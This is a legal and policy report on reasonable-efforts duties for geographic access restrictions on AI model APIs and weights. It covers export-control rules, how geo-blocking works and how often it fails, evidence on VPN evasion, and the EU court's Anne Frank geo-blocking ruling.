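# Access restrictions on AI model weights and APIs under a reasonable-efforts standard

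## Model access and the duty of reasonable efforts

AI developers often restrict who can use their models. A developer may shut out a whole country, companies with owners in that country, or named persons. Sometimes a government requires this, and sometimes the developer chooses to do it for commercial or security reasons. Some of those shut out will find a way around the restriction, so whoever writes or enforces it must decide how much the developer has to do about evasion. Other areas of law often answer that kind of question with a duty of reasonable efforts, which requires a party to take the steps a sensible party would take in the same circumstances, but not to guarantee the result.

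What such a duty can achieve depends heavily on how the model reaches its users.

### APIs and downloadable weights

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can sell use of a model without handing over the weights by keeping them on a server and offering an API (application programming interface). The user's program sends a request over the internet, and the server runs the model and returns the answer.

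Every API request passes through the provider's systems. The provider can see the account and IP address the request came from, usually has a payment method on file, and can read the request itself. It can refuse the request, log it, compare it with the previous month's traffic, or close the account. If the rules change, the provider can apply the new ones to all its users within a day.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, often under licence conditions. The developer, or the website that hosts the file, sees at most one connection from one address and perhaps a name typed into a form. The model then runs on the downloader's own machines, and the developer learns nothing about its use. The downloader can pass a copy to someone in an excluded country who has never visited the developer's site, and in practice the developer cannot reverse publication.

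Mixed arrangements are common. A developer may publish a model's weights and also run an API for it. The developer then controls access only to its own API, because other hosting firms can serve the same weights to users it turned away. The developer of a closed model may let a cloud company host it, and the cloud company must then do part of the checking.

The simplest territorial control on an API is geo-blocking, refusing access based on where a user appears to be. The server looks up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that matches addresses to countries. If the user connects through a VPN (virtual private network), which routes traffic through another computer, the server receives that computer's address instead. A provider that relies on geo-blocking alone can therefore only guess who is connecting and from where.

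### Conduct and result

Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct from a duty of result. Reasonable efforts is a duty of conduct, like a surgeon's duty to operate carefully without promising a cure. A courier who accepts a parcel has a duty of result, which is to deliver it.

Suppose a developer has undertaken to keep its model out of a certain country. It refuses connections from that country's addresses and declines payment cards from its banks. A student there switches on a VPN, signs up with a cousin's foreign card and has an essay corrected. Under a duty of result the developer is in breach from the first answer, and nothing it did beforehand helps. Under a duty of reasonable efforts the student's success settles very little. The argument moves to the block itself: whether the address database was up to date, what comparable firms check, what a further check would have cost and how many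 people it would have caught. (The European litigation over Anne Frank's manuscripts concerned a website with a block of roughly this kind.)

Now suppose the student writes to customer support, mentions the city he lives in, and the developer leaves the account open. The quality of the block is no longer much of a defense. Reasonable efforts depend on what a party knew at the time, so the developer has to do more as evidence of evasion comes in.

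"Best efforts" sounds stricter than "reasonable efforts", and in England the equivalent phrase is stricter. English courts have suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take one reasonable course of action, while "best endeavours" requires it to take all the reasonable courses open to it. American courts are less consistent, and many treat "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" as near synonyms unless the contract defines them. A drafter who wants specific checks is better off listing them than using a stronger adjective.

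"Reasonable care" is the standard of negligence law. People owe it to anyone their carelessness might injure, and a claim normally requires that someone has been harmed. The student's corrected essay harmed nobody, so negligence law fits territorial restrictions awkwardly. Its method of weighing the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm still applies.

Under US trade-secret law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. An owner who failed to do so loses the claim but has not, by that alone, wronged anyone. The case law provides useful examples because courts have long had to decide whether passwords, confidentiality agreements and limited circulation were enough, and they have not required perfect security. It does not help a developer that publishes its weights, because the weights are then no longer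 secret.

### Where a restriction comes from

A territorial restriction can rest on a statute, a government order, a contract or licence, or the company's own policy. The source of the restriction determines who can complain when someone gets past it and what the developer could lose.

In the United States, the main statutory route for restricting access is export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 act. In January 2025, BIS added a control specifically on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, as part of a package known as the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the next administration announced that it would not enforce the package. A new rule removed most of the package in November 2026, including the classification for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports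 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A government order is aimed at a particular company and can take effect much faster. BIS sends "is informed" letters, which tell one exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes BIS's growing use of these letters and the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models until Commerce lifted it at the end of the month. It also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations. Such a request is not binding, though HSF Kramer questions how voluntary cooperation is when export controls may follow a refusal.

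Whether export law covers API access is open to dispute. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter to Anthropic treats remote access to a model through an API as a controlled "release". But *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, recounts that BIS used to give different advice on cloud computing. BIS advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the supplier ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a model that answers questions from a server in the United States. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to widen its powers over remote access to technologies such as AI chips, and that the bill has not become law.

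A contract or licence binds only those who agreed to it. Terms of service can forbid use from a given country. An open-weight licence can contain a territorial exclusion, a term that grants no rights to people or companies in a named territory. In both cases the user carries the obligation and the developer may enforce it or not. The position reverses when the developer promises an investor, supplier or customer that it will keep the model out of some market, and there the developer has to make the efforts. (Export lawyers also use "licence" for a government permit, which is a different thing.)

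Company policy is the weakest source of access restrictions. A developer can adopt a list of excluded countries and drop it the same day, and outsiders can hold the developer to the list only if it is in a contract or a public statement with legal effect. A restriction may also have several sources, since a policy becomes a contract term once a user accepts it, and an order can then make the same exclusion compulsory.

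### What counts as knowledge

Several US export rules apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of some circumstance, such as a forbidden end use. BIS regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Conscious disregard of known facts and wilful avoidance of facts are both evidence of that awareness, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to look at its own records.

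Under this wording, carelessness alone does not count as knowledge. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to change this by adding a "reasonable person" test. It also proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current definition contains neither of the proposed phrases.

Enforcement has nonetheless drifted towards judging companies by what a careful company would have noticed. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, accepted a $140 million resolution over exports to a Chinese military university. The university was on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled items. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that the formal buyer, CSCC, had an address closely matching one on the university's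 campus. Some of Cadence's local staff wrote the two names side by side, technical staff installed hardware at university sites, and finance staff could find no internet presence or credit history for CSCC. The authorities combined what the company's departments knew, and nobody alleged that the one person in charge of export compliance knew any of it.

Cadence had also asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden user was involved, but NYU notes that the letter neither prevented nor reduced the penalty. API providers commonly take a similar precaution by having users tick a box to declare that they are not in an excluded country. That declaration should count for even less against other evidence than a corporate customer's letter did.

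The same case also involved something close to a duty of result. Several customers kept downloading controlled software after being added to the Entity List, because Cadence's system for cutting off such customers had gaps. Those downloads were violations too, despite the system, because no licence covered them. Reasonable efforts may therefore not be a full defence for a developer under US export control.

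BIS extended its knowledge standard in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter has knowledge that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. It calls for "robust due diligence" on customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, that is a warning sign, and the supplier is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the problem, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule is about hardware and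 affects access to models only indirectly. Jones Day notes that a licence may also be necessary where a data centre's customer uses the computing power to train or supply models for an excluded company.

These rules fit an API with millions of accounts rather badly, because a large provider can be nearly certain that some excluded users are getting through without having reason to suspect any given account. If "knowledge" of evasion in general were enough, every provider with an imperfect block would have it, and the only safe course would be to close the service. If knowledge has to concern an identifiable customer, the provider must act on accounts that show warning signs and may leave the rest alone. The definition refers only to "a circumstance" and does not settle which reading is correct. Cadence's case concerned one customer with a long trail of evidence, which makes the narrower reading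 more natural.

### The lack of a ready-made duty

No AI statute, bill or treaty proposal seems to require a developer to make reasonable efforts to keep a model out of a territory. This finding is provisional because new bills appear every month and treaty drafts are hard to trace. The closest text is the US Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues, but it places its burdens on those who evade restrictions.

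The bill targets foreign parties that distill closed American models, or train other models on their outputs, without permission. It covers only models whose owners keep the weights private and provide access through an API or a similar interface under their own terms, so it excludes open-weight models. It also targets "fraudulent account network providers", foreign persons who knowingly supply accounts that let excluded users get around the location restrictions in a developer's terms of service. Commerce would have to identify these providers and add to the Entity List those that had facilitated attacks. The President would have to freeze the US assets of the parties Commerce had identified. The bill exempts services that do nothing more than alter location information so that people can access the internet for free expression.

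The US Senate bill would impose no duties on developers, who could consult the Commerce Department and share information with it voluntarily. The bill would use public sanctions to back a private company's list of excluded countries without requiring the company to have such a list or enforce it well. It would also require Commerce to publish best practices for detecting and preventing the attacks it targets, and a court later deciding what "reasonable efforts" means might well start with those practices.

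The export rules for chips contain a closer analogue of the missing duty. A condition for certain export licences to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the recipient to "employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The condition shows how easily a rule can mix the two kinds of duty, because employing procedures is conduct and preventing access is a result. A recipient whose rigorous procedures failed once could not tell from the quoted wording alone whether it was in breach.

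The frontier-AI laws of California and New York require developers to guard against catastrophic harm, but they are not access rules. California's SB 53, which DLA Piper summarises in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires reasonable protections against unauthorised access or misuse that leads to "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This description of the act comes from the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), which was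 written before the legislature had passed its agreed amendments, so details of the final act may differ.

On these accounts, a user's country doesn't matter under either law. The student with the VPN is relevant only if his requests bear on a catastrophe, while a user in Sacramento who gets help with a nerve agent is relevant under both laws without breaching any territorial limit. One feature of the California law would still be worth borrowing. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An access duty could work the same way, with the developer writing down its checks in advance and the state holding it to them.

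A legislator or contract drafter who wants a reasonable-efforts duty for territorial access therefore has to assemble it from other fields. Contract law offers a measure of effort, export law offers a test for when a developer knows too much to proceed, and the chip rules show what customer checks might look like. None of them provides a figure for how many excluded users a sensible block may let through.

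## How a geographic block works and how often it fails

### One request through the block

Suppose a programmer in Nairobi has written an app that calls an AI model through an API. When a request arrives, the provider's server looks up the IP address it came from in a geolocation database, which holds one predicted location for each range of addresses, and gets back Kenya. Kenya is on the provider's list of supported countries, so the server checks the account's key and passes the request to the model. If Kenya were not on the list, the server would return an error without running the model.

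The address belongs to the computer that made the connection, which for an API is often not the user's own. Apps usually run on rented servers. If the Nairobi programmer rents one in Ireland, the lookup returns Ireland for every request the app makes, wherever the programmer and the app's users are. A chatbot's website is easier to block by location than an API, since most people open it on their own phone or laptop.

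A provider also has to choose when to run the lookup. If it checks only at sign-up, it misses a customer who later moves to an excluded country. Checking every request catches that customer, but it also locks out a permitted customer who is visiting that country on business.

The main American providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (for its Gemini API), publish lists of the places they serve and exclude everywhere else by default. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names China, Russia and Iran among the places where users cannot access OpenAI's API directly. It also reports that OpenAI warns of account suspension for using or reselling its API from an unsupported country, and that Anthropic forbids sales in unsupported regions. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also excluded any company majority-owned by owners from such regions, wherever the company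 operates, and an address lookup cannot detect ownership. The providers do not include reasons for leaving a country out in these lists. They can change the lists at any time, so a contract that relies on one should give the date of the version used.

Geo-blocking is easy to confuse with the regional settings that cloud companies offer. A customer can often choose to have its requests processed in a particular place, such as Frankfurt, usually to satisfy privacy rules or reduce delays. This setting determines where the model runs but doesn't limit who can send requests or where the answers go, so a provider could run a model only on German servers and still serve users in every excluded country.

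### Other evidence of location

Most providers hold more than an IP address, and each extra piece of evidence has its own weakness.

Lists of VPN and hosting addresses help to spot users who connect through a VPN or a rented server. *Characterizing the VPN Ecosystem in the Wild* (2023) describes one way researchers and companies compile them, which is to try to open a VPN connection to a great many addresses and note which ones respond. A match shows that the traffic came through a VPN server, but not where the user is or whether they are hiding anything, since many employers route all their staff's traffic through a VPN. Hosting addresses, which belong to data centres, are even less useful to an API provider. A video site can block them and lose few viewers, because viewers rarely connect from data centres, but an API's best customers do.

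The leading digits of a payment card identify the issuing bank and therefore the bank's country, which may not be the user's. Migrants, students and employees of foreign firms may hold cards issued in another country, and a free account may have no card. A phone number has much the same weakness, because it shows where the operator issued it, and people may keep their numbers when they move.

Account history is probably the best evidence of a user's location, because a false location has to be kept up for months and one lapse is enough to reveal it. An account warrants review if it normally connects from the Netherlands but occasionally connects for a few minutes from an excluded country, or if its billing address, working hours and support messages all match the same excluded city. Travel can produce some of the same patterns. Language is weak evidence, since there are Russian speakers in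 Riga and Chinese speakers in Singapore.

A geographic block does not identify a user's nationality, so even an accurate one could not have enforced the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

### Two kinds of error

A geographic block can admit users it should exclude or refuse users it should serve. Changing the rules usually reduces one error and increases the other.

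Suppose 100,000 people try to sign up with a hypothetical provider in a month, 98,000 of them in permitted countries and 2,000 in excluded ones. The provider first uses only the IP address lookup, then also refuses known VPN addresses, and finally adds a requirement for a card and a phone number from a permitted country.

| Rule | Excluded users admitted (of 2,000) | Permitted users refused (of 98,000) |
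|---|---|---|
| Address lookup only | 1,000 | 200 |
| Also refuse known VPN addresses | 300 | 5,000 |
| Also require a card and phone number from a permitted country | 100 | 9,000 |

The evasion rate, the share of excluded users who try to gain access and succeed, falls from 50% to 15% and then to 5% as the block is tightened. The first tightening keeps out 700 more excluded users but also turns away 4,800 more permitted ones, or about seven for each evader stopped. The second keeps out another 200 excluded users and turns away another 4,000 permitted ones, or twenty for each evader stopped.

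Permitted users outnumber excluded ones so heavily here that even a fairly accurate rule refuses mostly permitted users. Under the VPN rule, the provider refuses 6,700 people, about three-quarters of them permitted. A real provider can reduce these mistakes by asking users whose status is unclear for more evidence before refusing them. Whether twenty to one is too many depends on what an excluded user could do with the model.

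### How accurate the lookup is

The databases nearly always identify the correct country for people who are not hiding their location. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, gathered in February and March 2026. Each observation paired an IP address with the known location of either a measurement device, as reported by its operator, or a school that had run a speed test. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

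The databases were much less accurate at pinpointing a location than at identifying the country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. In Asia, more than half the predictions were off by over 100 km, yet Asia had the fewest predictions in the wrong country, because most of the wrong locations were still inside the right border. Errors within a country don't matter when the whole country is blocked, but they are too large for blocking a single region, and sanctions sometimes apply to a region such as Crimea.

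The wrong-country errors were also clustered. Many placed addresses in a neighbouring country, such as German addresses in France. Two of the databases placed 167 observations from Fiji, all on satellite connections, in the United States. A provider using either database to serve the United States but not Fiji would have accepted all of these connections, even if no user had tried to evade the block.

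Before the test, Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared at more than one location, because those were likely to be VPNs or shared connections. That was sensible for measuring databases, but it means the figure of under 1% doesn't cover the people a block is meant to stop, so a provider would be wrong to quote it as the failure rate of its block.

Older accuracy figures deserve more suspicion. When *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) appeared, database vendors were claiming at least 97% accuracy at country level, and outsiders had little data with known locations to test those claims. A 2011 evaluation found that none of the databases it examined came close to its claimed country-level accuracy, according to *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019). The databases have probably improved since, but testing methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

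### How well a provider can spot a VPN

There seems to be no published measurement of how often a website or API correctly recognises a VPN user. *A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) describes IP address lists as potentially very accurate for well-known commercial VPNs and less accurate for obscure ones, and warns that legitimate services can look like VPNs. This description is reasonable, but it includes no error rate that a court or regulator could use.

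Some impressive VPN detection results depend on a position in the network that an API provider does not have. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) describes a filter that an internet provider could use to detect connections made with OpenVPN, a common VPN protocol. Eight of the ten leading VPN companies sold a disguised service, and the filter flagged all eight. An internet provider can use this method because it carries the traffic between the user and the VPN server and can study its patterns. An API provider sees only the traffic that leaves the VPN server, so it must rely largely on address lists and its own account records. The researchers consider methods based on an address's reputation not robust against motivated users.

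Many sites do not try to block VPN users. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites through two commercial VPNs, using connections that appeared to come from places that require no age check. Only one site seemed to detect and refuse both VPNs, and it still accepted connections from cloud servers. Two others checked every visitor's age regardless of location, so using a VPN did not avoid the check.

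The result shows what a minimal geographic control looks like in an industry under legal pressure, and how little effort it takes to get past one. It doesn't show that VPN detection fails 153 times in 154, because an adult site earns money from visitors and has little reason to look hard for a VPN. An AI provider under a government order has more reason to look, and it usually has an account to examine as well.

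### What users do when a block goes up

The best-known natural experiment with an AI service dates from 1 April 2023, when OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban, based on other EU countries. Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the working week. These points are on Google's relative scale, where 100 marks the peak of search interest, so they do not measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

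The searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people stopped because they had found a way in, but the search data would look the same if people had given up. The researchers caution that searches may record only what people wanted to do.

They therefore looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several computers. Use of bridges, which are Tor's unlisted entry points, rose by roughly 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. They suggest that Italians preferred bridges because ChatGPT would find bridges harder to identify. This is doubtful, since a bridge hides the start of the route from the user's internet provider, and ChatGPT's servers receive traffic only from the last computer in the route.

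Their last piece of evidence is the work of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Other measures of their output showed no significant change, and neither did the work of developers who listed no organisation. The recovery is equally consistent with developers regaining access to ChatGPT and with their switching to other tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. *Beyond Code* (2025), by another team, reports that searches for VPNs rose during the ban and returned to normal once it ended, but the team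 could not observe whether any particular developer used one.

American age-verification laws offer a larger set of geo-blocking cases, because Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, generally responded to them by blocking whole states. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) reports that 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) records an exception in Louisiana, where Aylo checked ages through the state's digital ID.

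In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues compared searches in states with age-verification laws against a weighted mix of states without them. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored the laws were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches jumped 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

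The rise for the non-complying site matters at least as much as the rise for VPNs, because it suggests that many people who met a barrier went to a competitor without one. Someone shut out of one AI provider may likewise turn to another provider or to an open-weight model. The block has then worked in the sense that it kept the provider's model from that person, even if they end up with one nearly as good.

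Britain's figures are newer and have already changed once. From 25 July 2025 the Online Safety Act required many sites to check the ages of British visitors, and a visitor who appears to be abroad can often avoid the check. Ofcom, the communications regulator, first reported that daily users of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million and then fallen to 900,000 by November. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* explains that those numbers came from Apptopia, a data company. An Ofcom spokesperson told the news site ISPreview that Apptopia produces its estimates with models trained on several data sources.

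Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), using data from Similarweb, puts the number of daily VPN users in Britain at 2.2 million, up from 1.2 million before the age-assurance duty began, and finds that use has stayed high. Earlier figures from a different supplier suggested that the rise was temporary. Because changing the supplier reversed the trend, neither series is strong evidence.

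### What VPN figures cannot prove

A rise in VPN use after a block suggests that some people want to get round it. It doesn't show how many tried or how many succeeded, and calculating an evasion rate requires both numbers.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, the preprint of their American study, that Google's data don't show the absolute number of searches or the searchers' ages. The data also exclude people who go straight to a site. Someone who already has a VPN doesn't need to search for one, and the preprint cites a survey in which 46% of American adults said they use VPNs. Search data can therefore understate evasion as well as overstate it.

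App data come closer to measuring behaviour, but Ofcom's new series covers only phone and tablet apps, and Ofcom accepts that it cannot tell why people use them. Its web data show that daily visits to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third after the age checks began. But those data exclude anyone who turned on a VPN before opening the site, so some of the missing visitors may still be using these services and being counted as foreign users.

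*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17, which BMG Research conducted in May 2026. In the survey, 39% said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. Most of the successes involved simple checks, such as a tick box or a date of birth. Ten per cent of all the children said they had passed an age check by changing their apparent location. BMG did not report how many had tried that method and failed, so the survey does not provide an evasion rate for a geographic control.

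The surveys also disagree. In BMG's survey, 27% of the children who had got past a check had used a tool that changes their location. Ofcom cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters, also from 2026, in which only 7% of such children had used a VPN. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Children may also be reluctant to admit using these tools, particularly when a parent has just handed them the survey, as happened with most of BMG's sample.

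A provider could get better numbers by having people in excluded countries try to sign up for its service and counting how many succeed. No large AI provider appears to have published such a test. The result would also depend on who was trying. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing the use of AI models after training and judged that fifteen have a technical basis already in commercial use, but are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A geographic block probably follows the same pattern, stopping many casual users but very few determined ones.

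Published research gives the clearest sign that people in excluded places are accessing AI models. Zhang and colleagues traced 187 academic papers whose code called one of 17 unofficial services that resell access to models, and most of the authors worked in places such as China where the providers restrict access. Some of these services may not have supplied the model they advertised, so the papers do not prove 187 successful evasions. Where a service did pass requests on to the real model, the provider saw the address of the reseller's server, so a block on the researcher's country was not triggered.

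## How courts and regulators judge a block that users can evade

In July 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* on a website that blocked visitors from the Netherlands, although anyone there with a VPN could get in. The case was about copyright in a diary, but the judges had to decide when a block is good enough even though some people will certainly get past it. An AI provider that excludes certain countries has the same problem.

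### The manuscripts and the block

Anne Frank wrote her diary between 1942 and 1944, while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam. Her father published it in 1947 and later founded the Anne Frank Fonds (the Fund), a Swiss organisation that holds the copyright. The copyright has expired in Belgium and several other EU countries, but parts of the manuscripts are protected in the Netherlands until 2037. Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* traces the difference to a 1986 critical edition, in which those parts first appeared in print, and to Dutch transitional rules that kept the older terms for posthumous works.

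The Anne Frank Stichting (the Foundation), a separate body, maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam. In September 2021, the Foundation, the Dutch academy of sciences and a Belgian research association that owns the site's domain name put a scholarly edition of the manuscripts online. The edition is free and in Dutch, so many of its most likely readers live in a country where publishing it without the Fund's permission would infringe copyright.

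The site had two barriers. It looked up each visitor's IP address and refused anyone who appeared to be in a country where the manuscripts were still under copyright. Everyone else had to click a box declaring that they were in one of the listed public-domain countries. The box appeared below a warning that a false statement could make them liable for infringement. A reader in Utrecht could pass both barriers by using a VPN and making a false declaration.

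The Fund demanded that the publishers take the manuscripts down, and then asked the Dutch courts for an interim order. It lost at first instance and again on appeal. Both courts found that the publishers had made reasonable efforts to prevent or discourage access from the Netherlands, so the case began with the standard a drafter might choose for an AI restriction. Jacobi (2022), in *Dutch court rejects copyright infringement claim on Anne Frank's works*, was not fully convinced by the first ruling. He argued that mass evasion of a block, or encouragement of it, could still amount to infringement on a for-profit site.

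### The questions from the Dutch Supreme Court

EU law lets a copyright holder forbid any "communication to the public" of a work, and putting the work on a website normally counts as one. The dispute was therefore about whether the publishers had communicated the manuscripts to the public in the Netherlands.

The Dutch Supreme Court saw trouble in either answer. If the mere possibility of using a VPN were enough, nobody could safely put a work online anywhere in the EU while copyright survived in a single member state and the holder objected. If evasion never mattered, the holder could not fully assert its rights in the one country where it still had them. In November 2024 the court referred three questions to Luxembourg:

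- Does a publication on the internet count as a communication to the public of a country only if the publisher addresses it to that public, and how can a court tell?
- Does it count when people in that country can reach the site only by evading a state-of-the-art block, and does it matter how willing and able they are to do so, or whether the site has other deterrents?
- If it does count, is the publisher responsible even though the reader needed a VPN provider's help?

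The Supreme Court also suggested its own test, namely whether the publisher had taken all the technological measures that were "reasonably conceivable and feasible". The word "all" makes this much stricter than the lower courts' reasonable-efforts test, and closer to what English judges mean by best endeavours. The Court of Justice did not adopt the Supreme Court's test.

### How the Court of Justice reached its answer

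The Court of Justice of the European Union first imposed a duty to block. Anyone who publishes a work online, and who knows or ought to know that it is still under copyright in one member state, must use effective technological measures to keep out visitors from that state. A publisher who does not do so gives all internet users access to the work and infringes the copyright. Since a communication to the public requires only that people can reach the work, the publisher infringes even if nobody from that state ever visits the site.

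In *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), the Court had treated technical measures that copyright holders use to limit access to their works from other people's websites as evidence of whom the holders intended to reach. It now applied that idea by analogy to publishers who do not own the copyright. By installing an effective block, these publishers show that they intend to reach only readers in public-domain countries. A Dutch reader who evades the block and reads the manuscripts is not part of their public, so in law the publishers have not communicated the manuscripts to the Dutch public.

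The case therefore depends on what "effective" means. The Court took most of its test from *Nintendo* (2014), a case about the technical locks on games and consoles. A measure does not have to be absolutely effective. A national court must ask whether it is suitable for preventing the unauthorised acts, whether it goes further than necessary, and whether another measure would give comparable protection while interfering less with lawful activity. The court must also compare the cost and practicality of the available measures, and consider technological development, the possible ways round the measure and the territorial nature of copyright. Under this test, a court can fault a block for needlessly restricting lawful readers as well as for protecting the copyright too weakly.

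The Court left the Dutch Supreme Court to apply this test, but said that a block like this one "would seem to be effective as long as it is 'state of the art'". The fact that users can get round it with a VPN cannot "in itself and in all circumstances" be decisive. Otherwise copyright would have an excessive territorial scope, because the Fund could in practice keep the manuscripts from readers in Belgium, where it has no right to control publication. Wolters Kluwer adds that publishers would then either lock their sites down or stay offline, and the longest copyright term in any member state could become the effective term for the whole EU.

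The judges also considered controls that are harder to evade, such as a subscription, a password login, or access like that of a library terminal. They accepted that these might serve the Fund better, but thought they would probably upset the balance by depriving readers in public-domain countries of free access. This is the least supported part of the reasoning, because a free account takes a minute to set up and the Court cited no estimate of how many Belgian readers a login would put off or how many Dutch readers it would stop.

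The Court held that the green box declaration was not an effective measure, because it depended entirely on the user's willingness to answer honestly. This did not defeat the publishers' case, since the IP address block could still pass the test without the declaration.

If the block is ineffective, the publishers are responsible, not the VPN provider. A VPN is a lawful tool, and its provider does not itself give anyone access to the manuscripts, even if it knows some customers will use the service to reach them.

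The Court's adviser, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, had reached the same result in January 2026 but differed on some points. According to TorrentFreak's *Adviser of EU's Highest Court Backs VPN Neutrality*, he would have held a publisher liable only if its measures were "deliberately ineffective". Under the Court's test, a publisher who installs a block in good faith and then lets it fall out of date could also be liable. Rantos would also have treated VPN providers differently if they actively encouraged unlawful use, but the Court did not repeat that exception.

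### What "state of the art" leaves undecided

The Court did not define "state of the art" and left the Dutch Supreme Court to decide whether this block qualifies. That court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The Fund could still win if the block does not qualify, as PPC Land's *Anne Frank Fund loses EU court fight over geo-blocked website* notes.

Law firms already read the phrase in slightly different ways. CMS's *Geo-Blocking, VPNs and Territorial Reach* says an industry-standard measure fit for its purpose will likely be enough, provided the publisher keeps it up to date. *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), by De Brauw, which acted for the publishers, stresses that the standard "keeps pace with technological development". Common practice and current technology can differ widely. Most adult websites seem to let VPN users straight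 in, and it would be odd to call that the state of the art just because it is common.

The gap is widest on VPN lists, since the judgment does not settle whether a state-of-the-art block must refuse known VPN addresses. Refusing them is stricter than a plain country lookup and much less intrusive than a login. The Fund could argue that such lists exist, and that the Court told judges to consider both technological development and the ways round a block. The publishers could answer that the refusal would also block a Belgian reader whose employer routes all its traffic through a VPN. Both arguments remain available because, as Wolters Kluwer observes, the Court did not try to determine whether every conceivable extra measure would upset the balance.

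The Court also did not directly answer the Dutch judges' question about how willing and able people are to evade the block. It said that a block can be effective despite the risk of evasion if other factors counterbalance that risk, which suggests that in some cases they might not. Jacobi's argument about mass evasion therefore remains open, at least for a commercial site. The Court gave no figure for how much evasion would be too much.

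The ruling's reach is also unclear. Such rulings bind other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026). But the Court repeatedly tied its answer to a work published free of charge and already in the public domain in some member states. In *Copyright, Targeting and Geo-Blocking*, Smith (2026) calls this formulation highly fact-specific. He doubts that anyone can yet say whether the same approach covers websites based outside the EU, or whether the publisher's knowledge would matter in the same way in other cross-border disputes.

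### The British approach

British courts begin by asking whether a website targets the United Kingdom. In *TuneIn* (2021), a case about a service that gave access to internet radio stations, the Court of Appeal confirmed that UK copyright law does not apply merely because people in the country can open a site. The claimant must show that the site's operator directed its activity at the country. Smith explains that a court cannot infer targeting from the absence of a geographic block, because that would in effect make accessibility enough again.

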